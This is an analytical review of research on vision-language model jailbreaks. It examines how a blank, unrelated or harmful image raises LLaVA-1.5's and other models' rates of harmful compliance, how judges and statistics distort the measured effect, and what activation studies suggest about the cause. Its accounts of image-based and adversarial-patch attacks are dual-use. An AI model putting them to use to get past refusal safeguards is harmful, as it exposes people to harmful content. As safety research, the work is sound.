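Every condition in this comparison includes an image, so the table cannot show how much refusal the models lost relative to text alone. A blank image could have added 20 points to every row without changing the differences between columns. The best evidence of its effect is still *VLM-GUARD*'s small test, in which a blank image added 4 points on jailbreak prompts.

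### Reports that LLaVA refuses with an unrelated photograph

One early observation contradicts Liu and colleagues. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), a benchmark of image-based attacks, paired each malicious request with two pictures, a relevant one from a Google image search and an irrelevant one chosen at random from LLaVA-150K, a dataset for training LLaVA. The paper reports that LLaVA-1.5 refused or warned the user when given the irrelevant picture, but that harmful answers increased significantly with the relevant one.

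They suggested that this happens because a relevant picture activates the connection between vision and language, which developers usually train without safety examples. The model then fails to recognise that the request is harmful. With an irrelevant picture, on their account, the language model dominates and its refusal training works as before.

The results with blank images do not fit this explanation. A blank image is irrelevant to every request, so LLaVA-1.5 should have kept refusing when one was attached. Instead, it gave harmful answers far more often in both Li and colleagues' test and Liu and colleagues' test.

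The observation may be easier to reconcile with the other results because a model can give a warning and still comply. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used a keyword search and found phrases acknowledging a risk or a legal problem in a substantial fraction of LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful answers. In their example, the model listed steps for breaking into a personal device and then added that hacking is illegal. If *MM-SafetyBench*'s description of refusals and warnings included answers like this, the model may have lost more refusals with irrelevant pictures than the description suggests. The keyword search is rough, since a word such as "illegal" can appear in an answer without being a warning, but the example does contain both harmful instructions and a warning.

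Refusal loss is also partial. Even with photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 38% of the VLSafe requests, so anyone who tries a handful can easily get several refusals in a row.

Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, also show LLaVA-1.5 refusing harmful requests paired with unrelated pictures. In one example, it declines to explain how to make a bomb when the picture is a city skyline. One of their larger, systematic tests paired harmful requests from AdvBench with random COCO photographs, which makes it one of the clearer cases of unrelated images. Another combined ten harmful requests with ten safe pictures from the internet, giving 100 pairs, and connected the requests to the pictures with added endings such as "in this city?" These pairs are a less clean test because that wording encourages the model to use the picture.

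Bachu and colleagues tested whether it matters which layer of the image encoder supplies the vectors. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 layers, and the language model normally receives the output of the second-to-last. They stopped the encoder at earlier layers and passed on the output from there instead. Llama Guard judged the answers. On AdvBench with COCO photographs, the harmful-response rate averaged 51.20% over layers 17 to 24, 53.53% over layers 9 to 16 and 83.33% over layers 1 to 8. On the 100 custom pairs, the averages were 48.50%, 70.00% and 75.38%, in the same order.

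The 51.20% is not directly comparable with the 6.45% that Zong and colleagues measured on plain AdvBench requests without an image. The 51.20% is an average over eight encoder settings, only one of which LLaVA's training used, and the two studies used different judges. Bachu and colleagues designed their experiment to compare layers with each other, and it does not isolate the effect of a photograph on an unmodified model.

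It does show that the same photograph and request can produce very different rates of harmful answers depending on the form in which the picture reaches the language model. The size of the difference is less certain. Llama Guard labelled "Yes, I can make a bomb using common household items" as unsafe, although the answer contains no instructions, and the researchers note that stopping the encoder early sometimes made answers incomplete or incoherent. Part of the 83.33% may therefore be answers that agree to the request without giving any usable instructions.

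### What a harmful picture adds

If any picture weakens refusal in these models, one that depicts the subject of the request may weaken it further. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that pictures with more harmful content produced more harmful answers. Wei and colleagues used the same 750 requests, from the HADES set, with three kinds of informative picture: a generated image related to the request, an image of the harmful keyword in writing, and the two joined together. They kept the openly harmful wording of the text. They counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three checks classified it that way: a list of refusal phrases and two safety classifiers.

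| Model | Generated picture (%) | Written keyword (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.3 | 73.7 | 84.9 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 58.1 | 55.1 | 71.7 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 38.9 | 24.9 | 31.7 |

Li and colleagues measured a rate of 54.13% for LLaVA-1.5 on these requests with a blank image. That suggests a related harmful picture adds about 20 points to the 28-point increase from a blank one, but the estimate is rough because they used a different judge. Adding a written keyword to the generated picture increased harmful answers in LLaVA and ShareGPT4V but reduced them in InternVL-Chat, a larger model from another developer.

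The models above are older, but Wei and colleagues also gave the joined pictures to three generations of Qwen, Alibaba's open model family. Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the HADES requests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 11.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B to 2.4%. A 2025 Qwen model therefore gave far fewer harmful answers with an informative, harmful picture than LLaVA-1.5 gave with a blank one.

Different kinds of picture vary in many ways at once, including colours, shapes and the amount of writing. Wei and colleagues reduced this problem in a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B by keeping each HADES request and its generated picture the same and changing only the amount of noise. They made four copies of each picture, with noise levels of 100, 75, 50 and 25%. At 25% most of the scene is visible. At 100% nothing of the picture remains, so this is a true noise image, unlike the noisy photographs in Liu and colleagues'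 test.

LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers more often as the noise decreased and more of the harmful scene became visible. It gave them even more often with the clean picture, and most often when that picture came with the written keyword. The amount of recognisable harmful content therefore affects how often the model complies, in addition to any effect of having an image at all.

The test is a limited measure of refusal loss because the series begins with pure noise and has no text-only condition. It therefore measures the effect of adding visible content, but not the effect of attaching an image at all. Partial noise may also affect the encoder in ways that have little to do with how recognisable the scene is. Liu and colleagues' results reduce this second concern, because adding noise to harmless photographs raised the harmful-response rate in four of their six comparisons and lowered it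 in the other two.

Wei and colleagues also used CLIP to score the similarity between each picture and its text, then split the samples from three datasets into groups with low, medium and high similarity. Harmful answers were more frequent in the groups with higher similarity. Topic is an obvious confounder, because violence is easier to depict than financial fraud. The high-similarity group therefore probably contains different requests from the low-similarity one, and the model may answer harmful requests on some topics more often than on others.

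Their second similarity test avoids this. HADES has five generated pictures for every request, and Wei and colleagues ranked the five by similarity, so every rank contained the same requests. Harmful answers still increased with similarity, so the pictures must be responsible for the difference.

Neither test separates relevance from harmfulness. All the generated pictures illustrate harmful requests, so a picture that matches its request better probably also looks more harmful. Liu and colleagues' photographs were harmless, and they increased harmful answers no more reliably than blank images did. This suggests that the extra effect comes from harmful content and that a related but harmless picture adds little, though it is uncertain how closely those photographs matched the requests. A direct test would pair each request with four photographs, one for each combination of related or unrelated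 and harmless or harmful, and would also run the request with a blank image and with no image. *MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for separating the causes of multimodal jailbreaks, partly does this. Using matched harmful aims, it separately varies the framing of the prompt, the picture's relevance to the task, and whether the instruction arrives as text or in the image.

### Ordinary images as a baseline for attacks

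Some attacks optimise an image's pixels to make a model comply. To measure the effect of the optimisation, researchers need to compare the attack image with an ordinary image. If they compare it only with text alone, they will attribute to the optimisation harmful answers that an ordinary image would also have produced. For a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose rate on VLSafe rose by 55 points with a blank image, that error could be larger than the effect of the optimisation.

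Wei and colleagues optimised a patch covering the top quarter of the picture so that LLaVA-1.5-7B would be more likely to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. With the patch added to the joined pictures, the model gave harmful answers to 79% of 100 HADES requests. Without a patch, the same kind of picture had produced harmful answers to 84.9% of the larger set. The gap is small enough to be chance with 100 requests, and the patch also covered part of the harmful picture, which may have reduced the picture's effect. Still, there is no sign that the optimisation added anything to what the picture already did, although the patch would have looked like a powerful attack if compared only with text alone.

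*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) applies this kind of attack to the 13B versions of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which use a frozen Vicuna backbone. The paper describes both models as identical to text-only Vicuna when there is no image. Vicuna's refusals could therefore serve as the text-only baseline for both, if the prompt format and generation settings also matched. Adding an ordinary image to the same requests would then show how much the image input reduces refusals.

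The paper's MiniGPT-4 also uses Vicuna and its LLaVA uses Llama-2-13B-Chat, the reverse of the pairing in Li and colleagues' test. The losses they measured therefore may not hold for these versions.

InstructBLIP is missing from the comparisons that come closest to measuring refusal loss, and none of these studies gives a figure for how many refusals it loses with a blank, noise or unrelated image. Li and colleagues left it out of their 2024 blank-image test. Liu and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, and *JailBreakV*'s comparison of picture types covers only LLaVA-1.5. Bachu and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision, and Wei and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V, InternVL-Chat and Qwen models.

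InstructBLIP probably loses some refusals, since it is built much like MiniGPT-4, which refused less often when given a blank image. But InstructBLIP's image vectors can change with the request, and results from LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 cannot show whether this makes the loss larger or smaller.

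## How well the effect replicates on LLaVA, and why its measured size varies

At least four research groups have each given LLaVA-1.5-7B a set of harmful requests both with and without a blank image. The rate of harmful answers rose in every test, by 4 to 55 percentage points. The table also gives each change as an odds ratio, which accounts for the starting rate and is explained below.

| Requests | Tested by | Number | Text-only (%) | Blank image (%) | Change (points) | Odds ratio |
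|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | Li and colleagues | 750 | 26.13 | 54.13 | +28.00 | 3.3 |
| VLSafe | Liu and colleagues | 888 | 1.91 | 56.87 | +54.96 | 68 |
| JailbreakLLMs | Liu and colleagues | 330 | 12.73 | 23.94 | +11.21 | 2.2 |
| Harmful instructions | *VLM-GUARD* | 100 | 15 | 34 | +19 | 2.9 |
| The same kind, in jailbreak prompts | *VLM-GUARD* | 100 | 42 | 46 | +4 | 1.2 |
| OR-Bench, harmful requests | Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 37 | 76 | +39 | 5.4 |

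The last row is a replication from September 2026. Zhang and colleagues had found that a blank image made several newer models refuse more, and they chose LLaVA-1.5-7B because earlier work predicted that it would refuse less. They took 100 requests from the harmful part of OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judged the answers by the criteria of HarmBench, a standard test of harmful compliance. With the blank image, 39 answers changed from harmless to harmful, and none changed the other way.

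The same model also refused fewer harmless but sensitive questions when they came with the blank image, 2% instead of 10%. It stopped refusing nine questions and started refusing one. That would fit a general shift towards answering, but the result was no longer significant after correction for the ten tests in that group.

The earlier prediction came from Wei and colleagues, who write in their introduction that a blank image raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on the HADES requests by 28.13 points. The table omits this figure because it may not be a separate measurement. The introduction doesn't include the two underlying rates or identify the judge. On 750 requests, the rise equals 211 answers, one more than the 210 in the 2024 study. The rest of the paper uses a different judging method from that study, and two judges would be unlikely to agree so closely. The figure could also come from an error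 in copying the older result, since subtracting 26 instead of 26.13 from 54.13 gives 28.13. Either way, the prediction was made before the new test, which confirmed it.

### Differences between the requests

The two results from Liu and colleagues are the clearest evidence that the choice of requests matters. With the same model, judge and kind of image, harmful answers rose by 55 points on VLSafe but by only 11 on JailbreakLLMs. Without an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered almost all of VLSafe's openly malicious requests safely, so its rate of harmful answers had a lot of room to rise. The JailbreakLLMs prompts are designed to get around refusals, and 42 of the 330 succeeded without an image. *VLM-GUARD*'s two results follow the same pattern.

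This does not fully explain the small rise on JailbreakLLMs. Even with the blank image, 251 of those prompts got a safe answer, so the rise could have been much larger. Some prompts may have confused the model into harmless rambling, which this judge would count as safe.

Topic also makes a difference among requests written in the same style. Li and colleagues give LLaVA-1.5's rates for each of the five topics in HADES:

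| Topic | Text-only (%) | Blank image (%) | Change (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal abuse | 22.00 | 38.00 | +16.00 | 2.2 |
| Self-harm | 10.00 | 30.67 | +20.67 | 4.0 |
| Financial crime | 40.00 | 66.67 | +26.67 | 3.0 |
| Violence | 30.67 | 67.33 | +36.66 | 4.7 |
| Privacy violation | 28.00 | 68.00 | +40.00 | 5.5 |

The rise was 24 points larger for privacy requests than for animal abuse. With 150 requests per topic, the margin of error on that gap is about 15 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the 2024 study had used only privacy requests, it would have reported a loss of 40 points, almost the same as the 39 points in the 2026 replication.

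The replication may cover a narrow range of topics, because Zhang and colleagues used only the first 100 rows of each benchmark file. They later noticed that for the harmless sensitive questions, those rows covered only two of the benchmark's ten categories, deception and harassment. They repeated that part of the study with all ten categories on three other models, but not on LLaVA. If the file of harmful requests is also grouped by category, the 39 points may describe only a few kinds of harm.

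The blank images are a less likely cause of the variation, because LLaVA-1.5 turns an image of any size into the same number of vectors.

### The starting rate: percentage points and odds ratios

The rate of harmful answers without an image limits how far that rate can rise or fall when an image is added. A model that already answers 90% of a set of requests harmfully can get worse by at most 10 points. A model that refuses nearly everything has room for a large rise, but its refusals may be so robust that a moderate effect from the image changes few answers.

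Odds are one way to allow for this. The odds of a harmful answer are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of all other answers. For a rate R, they are R / (1 − R). The odds ratio compares the odds with and without the image:

odds ratio = [R(blank) / (1 − R(blank))] ÷ [R(text-only) / (1 − R(text-only))]

An odds ratio of 1 means that the image made no difference. On the HADES requests, LLaVA-1.5 gave 196 harmful answers and 554 others without an image, so the odds of a harmful answer were 0.354. With the blank image, it gave 406 and 344, for odds of 1.180 and an odds ratio of about 3.3. MiniGPT-4 gave 21 harmful answers and 729 others without an image, and 66 and 684 with one. Its odds rose from 0.029 to 0.096, which is also a ratio of about 3.3.

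Which of the two models lost more refusal therefore depends on the measure. LLaVA-1.5 lost more in percentage points (28, against 6 for MiniGPT-4). MiniGPT-4 lost more in relative terms, because its rate of harmful answers tripled while LLaVA-1.5's doubled. Their odds ratios were the same, but that match is partly luck. MiniGPT-4 gave only 21 harmful answers without an image, so its true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 5.5.

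The same odds ratio can produce very different changes in percentage points. With an odds ratio of 3.3, the share of harmful requests answered rises from 2% to about 6% (4 points), from 25% to about 52% (27 points), or from 90% to about 97% (7 points). A study can therefore report a small percentage-point loss of refusals just because the model already refused, or already answered, nearly all the requests.

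The starting rate doesn't explain all the variation in LLaVA-1.5-7B's results. If it did, the odds ratios would be similar, but they range from 1.2 to 68 and vary even more than the changes in percentage points. VLSafe is the main exception. At an odds ratio of 3.3, its text-only rate of 1.91% would have risen to only 6%, but it rose to 57% with a blank image. The low starting rate should have kept the rise small, so something about the requests or the judge must have made it large.

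VLSafe's odds ratio is also imprecise, because it depends on about 17 harmful answers to requests without an image. If the judge had marked ten more text-only answers as harmful, the ratio would have fallen from 68 to 42, but the change in the rate of harmful answers would have shrunk by only about one percentage point.

Percentage points are the better measure for estimating how many extra harmful answers to expect from a model, as long as the requests are similar to those in the test. Odds ratios are more useful for comparing models that start from different rates. Readers can work out either measure if a paper gives both underlying rates, but not if it gives only a difference such as "+28".

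### What the judge counts as harmful

Li et al., Liu et al. and Zhang et al. all used models to judge whether an answer was harmful. This method would count an answer that only describes a white picture as safe, while a search for refusal phrases would count it as harmful because it contains no refusal.

Wei and colleagues describe the weaknesses of both phrase matching and model judges. A short list of refusal phrases misses some refusals, a long one flags answers that aren't refusals, and no single list suits every model's style. Their own list contains "Sorry" and "As an", so harmful instructions that include the words "As an alternative" would count as a refusal. A model used as a judge can miss a harmful answer that is incomplete or avoids explicit words, and can misclassify a safe answer that is complicated.

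Wei and colleagues combined this list with two safety classifiers and used the majority result, which reduces the influence of any one judge. If a reply contains no refusal phrase, the list method counts it as harmful, so a mistake by either classifier is enough to mark a harmless description as harmful. If harmful instructions contain a phrase from the list, they are marked harmful only when both classifiers flag them. Wei and colleagues also stopped generation after 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, so the judging could not take into account a warning or further instructions after that point. The 2026 replication allowed more than 16,000 tokens.

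A simple calculation shows how such errors affect a measured loss. Suppose a judge correctly flags a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If the true harmful-response rate is R, the judge will report

f + (s − f) · R

When s and f are the same with and without an image, subtracting the two reported rates removes the first term:

measured change = (s − f) · true change

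For example, suppose the true rate of harmful answers rises from 20% to 70%. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would report 22% and 64.5%, a rise of 42.5 points instead of 50. A stricter judge that catches half of the harmful answers and flags no harmless ones would report a rise of 25 points. Both judges would detect the increase, but their estimates of its size would differ widely. The true odds ratio is 9.3, but it would be measured as 6.4 with the first judge and 4.8 with the second.

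Zhang and colleagues argue that an overly strict or lenient judge affects both conditions alike and leaves the difference between them intact. That is true only if the judge adds or removes the same number of harmful answers in each condition. If the judge misses a fixed share of harmful answers, the difference shrinks by the same share. Zhang and colleagues also report that judges can differ by a factor of two to four in how many of the same answers they call harmful, so the choice of judge could in principle have a large effect on the measured difference. But most of those disagreements were about partly finished computer code, which is probably less common in LLaVA's answers to plain requests.

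GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro measured similar effects from adding an image in the cases that both judged. On Mistral's open model Pixtral-12B, a blank image raised the harmful-response rate by 33 points according to GPT-5 mini and by 30 according to Gemini. The two judges also scored how often three commercial models refused harmless questions. Gemini found 2 to 12 points more refusals than GPT-5 mini in every condition, but their measurements of the change caused by the image differed by less than 5 points. Only GPT-5 mini scored LLaVA's answers, so these checks do not cover LLaVA.

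A more serious problem would be an image that changes how the judge reads an answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA receives a request about phishing. Without an image, the model first says that this is illegal and unethical, then answers anyway. With the blank image, its reply begins "Here is a detailed guide:". They take this as evidence that the effect is not an artefact of the judge, but it could also support the opposite conclusion. The model answered in both cases, so if the judge marked only the second reply as harmful, the recorded change was the loss of a warning, not of a refusal. If many of the 39 changed answers were like this, the loss of outright refusals would be smaller than 39 points.

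Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini with human labels on 100 responses to harmless questions from another of their studies. GPT-5 mini overcounted refusals by 4.1 points without an image and 7.8 with one, which would make a loss of refusal look slightly smaller than it was. With about 50 responses per condition, the error could instead exaggerate a loss by up to 8 points. That is well below LLaVA's 39-point effect, but the other study's images carried content, and its labels concerned refusal instead of harm. For harm, GPT-5 mini's agreement with human labels was moderately good, at 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

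No two of the LLaVA tests in the table used the same requests with different judges, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 28 and 55 points is due to the requests and how much is due to the judge. The gap between 55 and 11 points is easier to interpret because both figures come from the same judge.

### Sampling error and paired tests

Some variation would remain even with identical judges, because every test uses a limited sample of requests. For a rate R measured on N requests, the standard error is

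√[R · (1 − R) / N]

With 750 requests, LLaVA-1.5's text-only rate of 26.13% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and its blank-image rate of 54.13% has a standard error of 1.8 points. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or about 2.4 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so the estimated difference is 28 points, give or take 4.8.

The true margin is probably a little wider, because each keyword has three requests and a model is likely to respond to them similarly. In the extreme case, where all three always had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be only 250 requests and the margin would be 8.2 points. LLaVA-1.5's loss would still be far outside that margin.

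The rises on VLSafe and JailbreakLLMs have margins of error of about 3 and 6 points, so chance cannot explain the 44-point gap between them. The 2024 and 2026 results, 28 and 39 points, differ by 11 points, which is about the margin of error for that difference, so the underlying effects could be similar.

GPT-4V's drop from 36 harmful answers to 29 is well within sampling error. The drop is 0.9 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.1, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of about 1.

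These calculations treat the two conditions as if they used different requests. In fact they used the same ones, and a paired test takes advantage of this by comparing each request with itself. The results of the 2026 replication on LLaVA-1.5-7B can be laid out in this way:

| | Harmful with blank image | Not harmful with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful without an image | 37 | 0 |
| Not harmful without an image | 39 | 24 |

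McNemar's test uses only the 39 requests whose outcome changed. If the image had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of all 39 going the same way, in either direction, is

2 × (1/2)³⁹ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹²

Zhang and colleagues report this figure. An ordinary test of 37% against 76%, which ignores the pairing, gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, several thousand times larger. The ordinary test is weaker because it treats differences in how readily a model answers each request as noise. The paired test removes those differences, which also reduces the margin of error on the 39-point difference from about 13 points to about 10.

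None of the 37 requests that LLaVA had answered harmfully without an image got a harmless answer when an image was added. This suggests that random variation between runs doesn't fully explain the effect, since it would normally turn some harmful answers into harmless ones as well as the reverse.

The tiny probability means that the blank image almost certainly affected LLaVA's answers to these 100 requests, as this judge scored them. It is not evidence of whether the loss would be 39 points on other requests. Pairing does not make the requests more representative or the judge more accurate.

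Pairing results by request could matter most for small changes such as GPT-4V's. Li and colleagues report its total rates, which do not show which requests got a different result. If the 29 requests that got harmful answers with the blank image were all among the 36 that did originally, then seven answers changed, all from harmful to safe, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.016. If the two groups did not overlap, 36 answers became safe and 29 became harmful, and the p-value is about 0.46. The published rates are therefore compatible with either a fairly convincing improvement in safety or no effect.

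## What an uninformative image does inside the model

Adding a blank, irrelevant image to a request changes how often LLaVA-1.5 refuses it. Three research groups compared the model's activations with and without an image to find out why. Liu and colleagues found that any image, even a blank one, moves a request's activation away from those of text-only requests. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that this shift causes the model to represent harmful requests as safe. Wei and colleagues argue instead that the model still represents these requests as harmful but fails to refuse them.

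### The representation shift

All three groups study the activation at the last input token, which is a list of several thousand numbers at each layer. By that token, the model has processed the image and the whole request, and it uses this activation to compute the first word of its answer.

With T for the text of a request and I for an image, the representation shift at a given layer is

Δh = h(I, T) − h(T)

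h(I, T) is the last-token activation with the image, and h(T) is the same activation without it. For a blank image, the shift measures the full effect of attaching the file, including any change in the prompt format.

An invented example with two numbers instead of thousands shows how this works. Suppose the first number rises with how harmless a request seems to the model, and the second with how inclined the model is to answer. A harmful request has the activation (1, 1) on its own and (2, 4) with a blank image, so

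Δh = (2, 4) − (1, 1) = (1, 3)

The length of this shift is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. The image has made the request seem slightly more harmless and has increased the model's tendency to answer much more. The numbers in a real activation aren't labeled with meanings like these, so researchers have to choose a direction in which to measure the shift. Zou's and Wei's groups chose different directions, which explains much of their disagreement.

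### Any image moves the activation

Liu and colleagues took top-layer activations for the same five versions of each request that they had used to measure harmful answers. They plotted these activations in two dimensions, using the first two directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most.

In all three models, requests with an image formed one cluster, whether the image was blank, a noisy photograph or an ordinary photograph. Requests without an image formed another, whether or not they included a caption. The gap between the clusters was clearer for VLSafe's plain requests than for the JailbreakLLMs prompts.

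Their explanation is that developers train the image encoder and the language model separately, so the two produce vectors in different regions. The language model learned refusal from text, and an image moves the request outside the region where that training works. LLaVA's components were only partly trained separately, since they also had a joint training stage, but that stage had no category for refusals.

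Liu and colleagues also express the idea as an equation. If I₀ is an image without meaning, then

h(I, T) = h*(I, T) + α · [h(I₀, T) − h(T)]

The term in brackets is the representation shift from an uninformative image. h* is the activation of an ideal model that uses the image's content without any side effect on refusal, and α, from 0 to 1, is the strength of that side effect. If the attached image is blank and α is 1, the equation reduces to h* = h(T), so the ideal model would treat the request as if it had no image. For a photograph, the equation assumes that the side effect is the same as for a blank image and that the effect of the content adds to it. The overlap between photographs and blank images in the plots makes this assumption plausible but doesn't test it.

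The researchers estimate a common shift for a whole dataset by computing the difference between the two activations for each request and taking the first principal component of those differences. Standard PCA subtracts the average difference first. If they used standard PCA, they found the direction in which the shifts vary most between requests, which may not be the shift that the requests share. If a blank image shifted every request identically, subtracting the average would leave only zeros, and standard PCA would not identify any direction.

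The clusters match the models' behaviour, since all three kinds of image increased harmful answers by similar amounts and captions had little effect on VLSafe. However, they are weak evidence about the cause, because PCA shows what varies most, which is not necessarily what controls refusal, and any large change in the input might produce its own cluster. All the requests were harmful, so the plots cannot show whether an image moves their representations towards those of harmless requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B also answered 43% of the VLSafe requests safely with a blank image, and the plots do not distinguish these from the requests it answered harmfully.

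Using the top layer adds another difficulty, because the model converts the activation there directly into probabilities for the first word of the answer. If an image changes that word from "Sorry" to "Here", the activation must change too, so part of the gap between the clusters could result from the lost refusals.

### The "seems safer" account

Zou and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests to see where an image moves the activations of a harmful one. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label, here "safe" or "unsafe", from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If a probe predicts well on requests it has not seen, the activation contains information about the label in an easily accessible form.

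They took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training conversations. Each request had three versions, with a picture, an image of written text, or both. For the text-only condition, they replaced the image with the model's own caption. They trained the probes on 128 requests of each kind and tested them on the other 32 of each.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy in the middle layers |
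|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | About 90% |
| Text with images | Text with images | About 65% |
| Text | Text with images | About 60% |

With images attached, the text-trained probe's accuracy fell from 90% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. It mostly erred by labelling harmful requests as safe, which it did for about 70% of them, while it labelled about 95% of the harmless requests correctly. The test set had only 64 different requests, so the 65% has a margin of error of about 12 points. This leaves it unclear how much information about harm remains, but the drop from 90% is too large to be chance.

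The first two rows were similar for both models. MiniGPT-4 has a frozen language model, so this effect does not depend on changes to the language model's weights.

The researchers then defined a safety direction, s, as the average activation of harmless text-only requests minus that of harmful ones. They computed the average shift caused by an image, m, and compared the two by their cosine:

s = mean h(harmless text) − mean h(harmful text)

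cos(m, s) = (m · s) / (|m| · |s|)

The closer the cosine is to 1, the more directly the image moves requests from harmful text towards harmless text. The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model went on to answer and below 0.2 for those it refused. Zou and colleagues describe both the cosine and the harmful-response rate as positive with a blank image, but they show the values only as a point on a chart. They conclude that the shift comes from the visual modality itself and not from anything the image depicts.

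The same chart plots cosine against harmful-response rate for four sets of requests, and the researchers describe a clear positive correlation. But only the set with blank images adds an independent point. Of the other three, one contains only answered requests and one only refused requests, so their rates are 100% and 0% by definition. The third combines those two, so its average shift is a weighted average of theirs.

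Zou and colleagues also asked several models to answer yes or no to whether each request was harmful. The models judged requests with images less accurately than text-only requests. This is more direct evidence than a probe, because it measures a judgement the model can express.

### Whether the image or the wording made the difference

Wei and colleagues object that these experiments moved the harmful content out of the text. In this kind of data, a request to demonstrate how to hack into personal devices becomes a request to demonstrate "this activity", with a picture of hacking. The new wording alone could explain why the model stops refusing. Some harms, such as fraud or invasion of privacy, are also hard to depict, so the image may not show what the request is about.

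Zou and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the text of their harmful requests contains nothing malicious and that the model needs the image to understand them. In the text-only version, a caption describes the image. The drop in accuracy from 90% to 65% could therefore mean that the model failed to recognize the harm in the image. That would be a different problem from a blank image weakening refusal of a request whose text is plainly harmful.

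Their behavioural results show why this matters. On the eight topics they used for the activation study, the average harmful-response rates were as follows:

| Model | Openly harmful text, no image (%) | Reworded text, generated picture (%) | Reworded text, written keyword (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22 | 18 | 53 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 26 | 21 | 57 |

The rate fell slightly with the generated pictures, though it should have risen if any image made a request seem safer. The fall came mostly from the malware requests, and without them LLaVA's rates were about 17% in both conditions. The wording also changed along with the image, so the fall is not good evidence against that explanation.

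The test with blank images avoids most of this problem. Zou and colleagues paired each request in their text-only harmful set with a blank image, and by their definition of that set, the requests include the captions. The harmful content was therefore in the words, which were the same with and without the image, so any shift must come from attaching the image.

This test provides limited evidence, though, because a positive cosine could be small. The activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a weak alignment would stand out from chance. But real activations are not spread evenly in all directions, and an unrelated change to the input might also produce a positive cosine. Adding irrelevant text to the same requests and measuring the cosine of that shift would be a useful control.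 The probe results in the table also come from informative images, so they don't show that a blank image makes harm harder to detect.

A more basic problem is what the safety direction measures. The model mostly refuses the harmful text-only requests and answers the harmless ones. The direction from one group to the other therefore combines two changes, from harmful to harmless and from refusing to answering. In the invented example, suppose harmful text has an average activation of (1, 1) and harmless text has (5, 5). The safety direction is (4, 4), and its cosine with the blank image's shift of (1, 3) is

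(1 × 4 + 3 × 4) / (√10 × √32) ≈ 0.89

This cosine is very high, yet the request has moved only a quarter of the way from harmful to harmless on the first number, and three quarters of the way from refusing to answering on the second. We would therefore expect a high cosine with s whether the request seemed safer to the model or the model recognised the harm and answered anyway.

The harmless requests come from the conversations about photographs used to train LLaVA, so the safety direction may also point towards ordinary questions about pictures. Attaching any image could then move a request in that direction without affecting how harmful it seems.

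### The "recognises but does not refuse" account

To avoid the problem of wording, Wei and colleagues kept the harmful request in the text. They used 7,290 harmful text-image pairs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and 3,000 harmless pairs from LLaVA's training data. They divided the harmful pairs into those the model answered and those it refused.

In a PCA plot of activations at layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the harmful requests that the model answered formed their own group. They would be expected to lie among the harmless requests if the model represented them as harmless. The first component separated harmless requests from all the harmful ones, and the second separated refused requests from answered ones. In the full activation space, answered requests were also close to their own average, while the other two groups were much farther from it.

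Linear probes also separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B gave similar results.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a harmful request with an image looks the same inside the model as a harmless one, but weaker evidence that the model recognises harm as such. A probe could succeed by detecting harmful words in the text, even if the model doesn't use them to decide whether to refuse. The harmful requests also came with generated pictures and written keywords, while the harmless ones came from conversations about ordinary photographs, so a probe could partly be detecting the kind of image.

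Pairing the same picture with a harmful and a harmless instruction would remove that difference. VLGuard, the dataset that Guo and colleagues used for their plots, does this for its safe pictures. Wei and colleagues include Guo and colleagues' study in their objection about harm hidden in images, but the objection applies to only part of the study's data. The plots' bigger weakness is that they average over image vectors.

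The separation between refused and answered requests is less surprising. The last-token activation determines how the response begins, so in the deepest layers it should differ between a refusal and an answer, whatever the explanation for the refusal loss.

### The jailbreak direction

Wei and colleagues use this separation to define what they call the jailbreak direction, d. It points from the average activation of refused harmful requests, μ(refused), to that of answered ones, μ(answered), and has a length of 1. All these requests include images:

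d = [μ(answered) − μ(refused)] / |μ(answered) − μ(refused)|

They then project each request's representation shift onto this direction:

p = Δh · d

The projection p measures how far the image moves the request from refusal towards a harmful answer. In the invented example, suppose refused requests average (2, 1) and answered requests average (2, 5). The jailbreak direction d is then (0, 1), and the projection of the blank image's shift is 3. Both averages are for harmful requests, so d, unlike the safety direction, should contain little of the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

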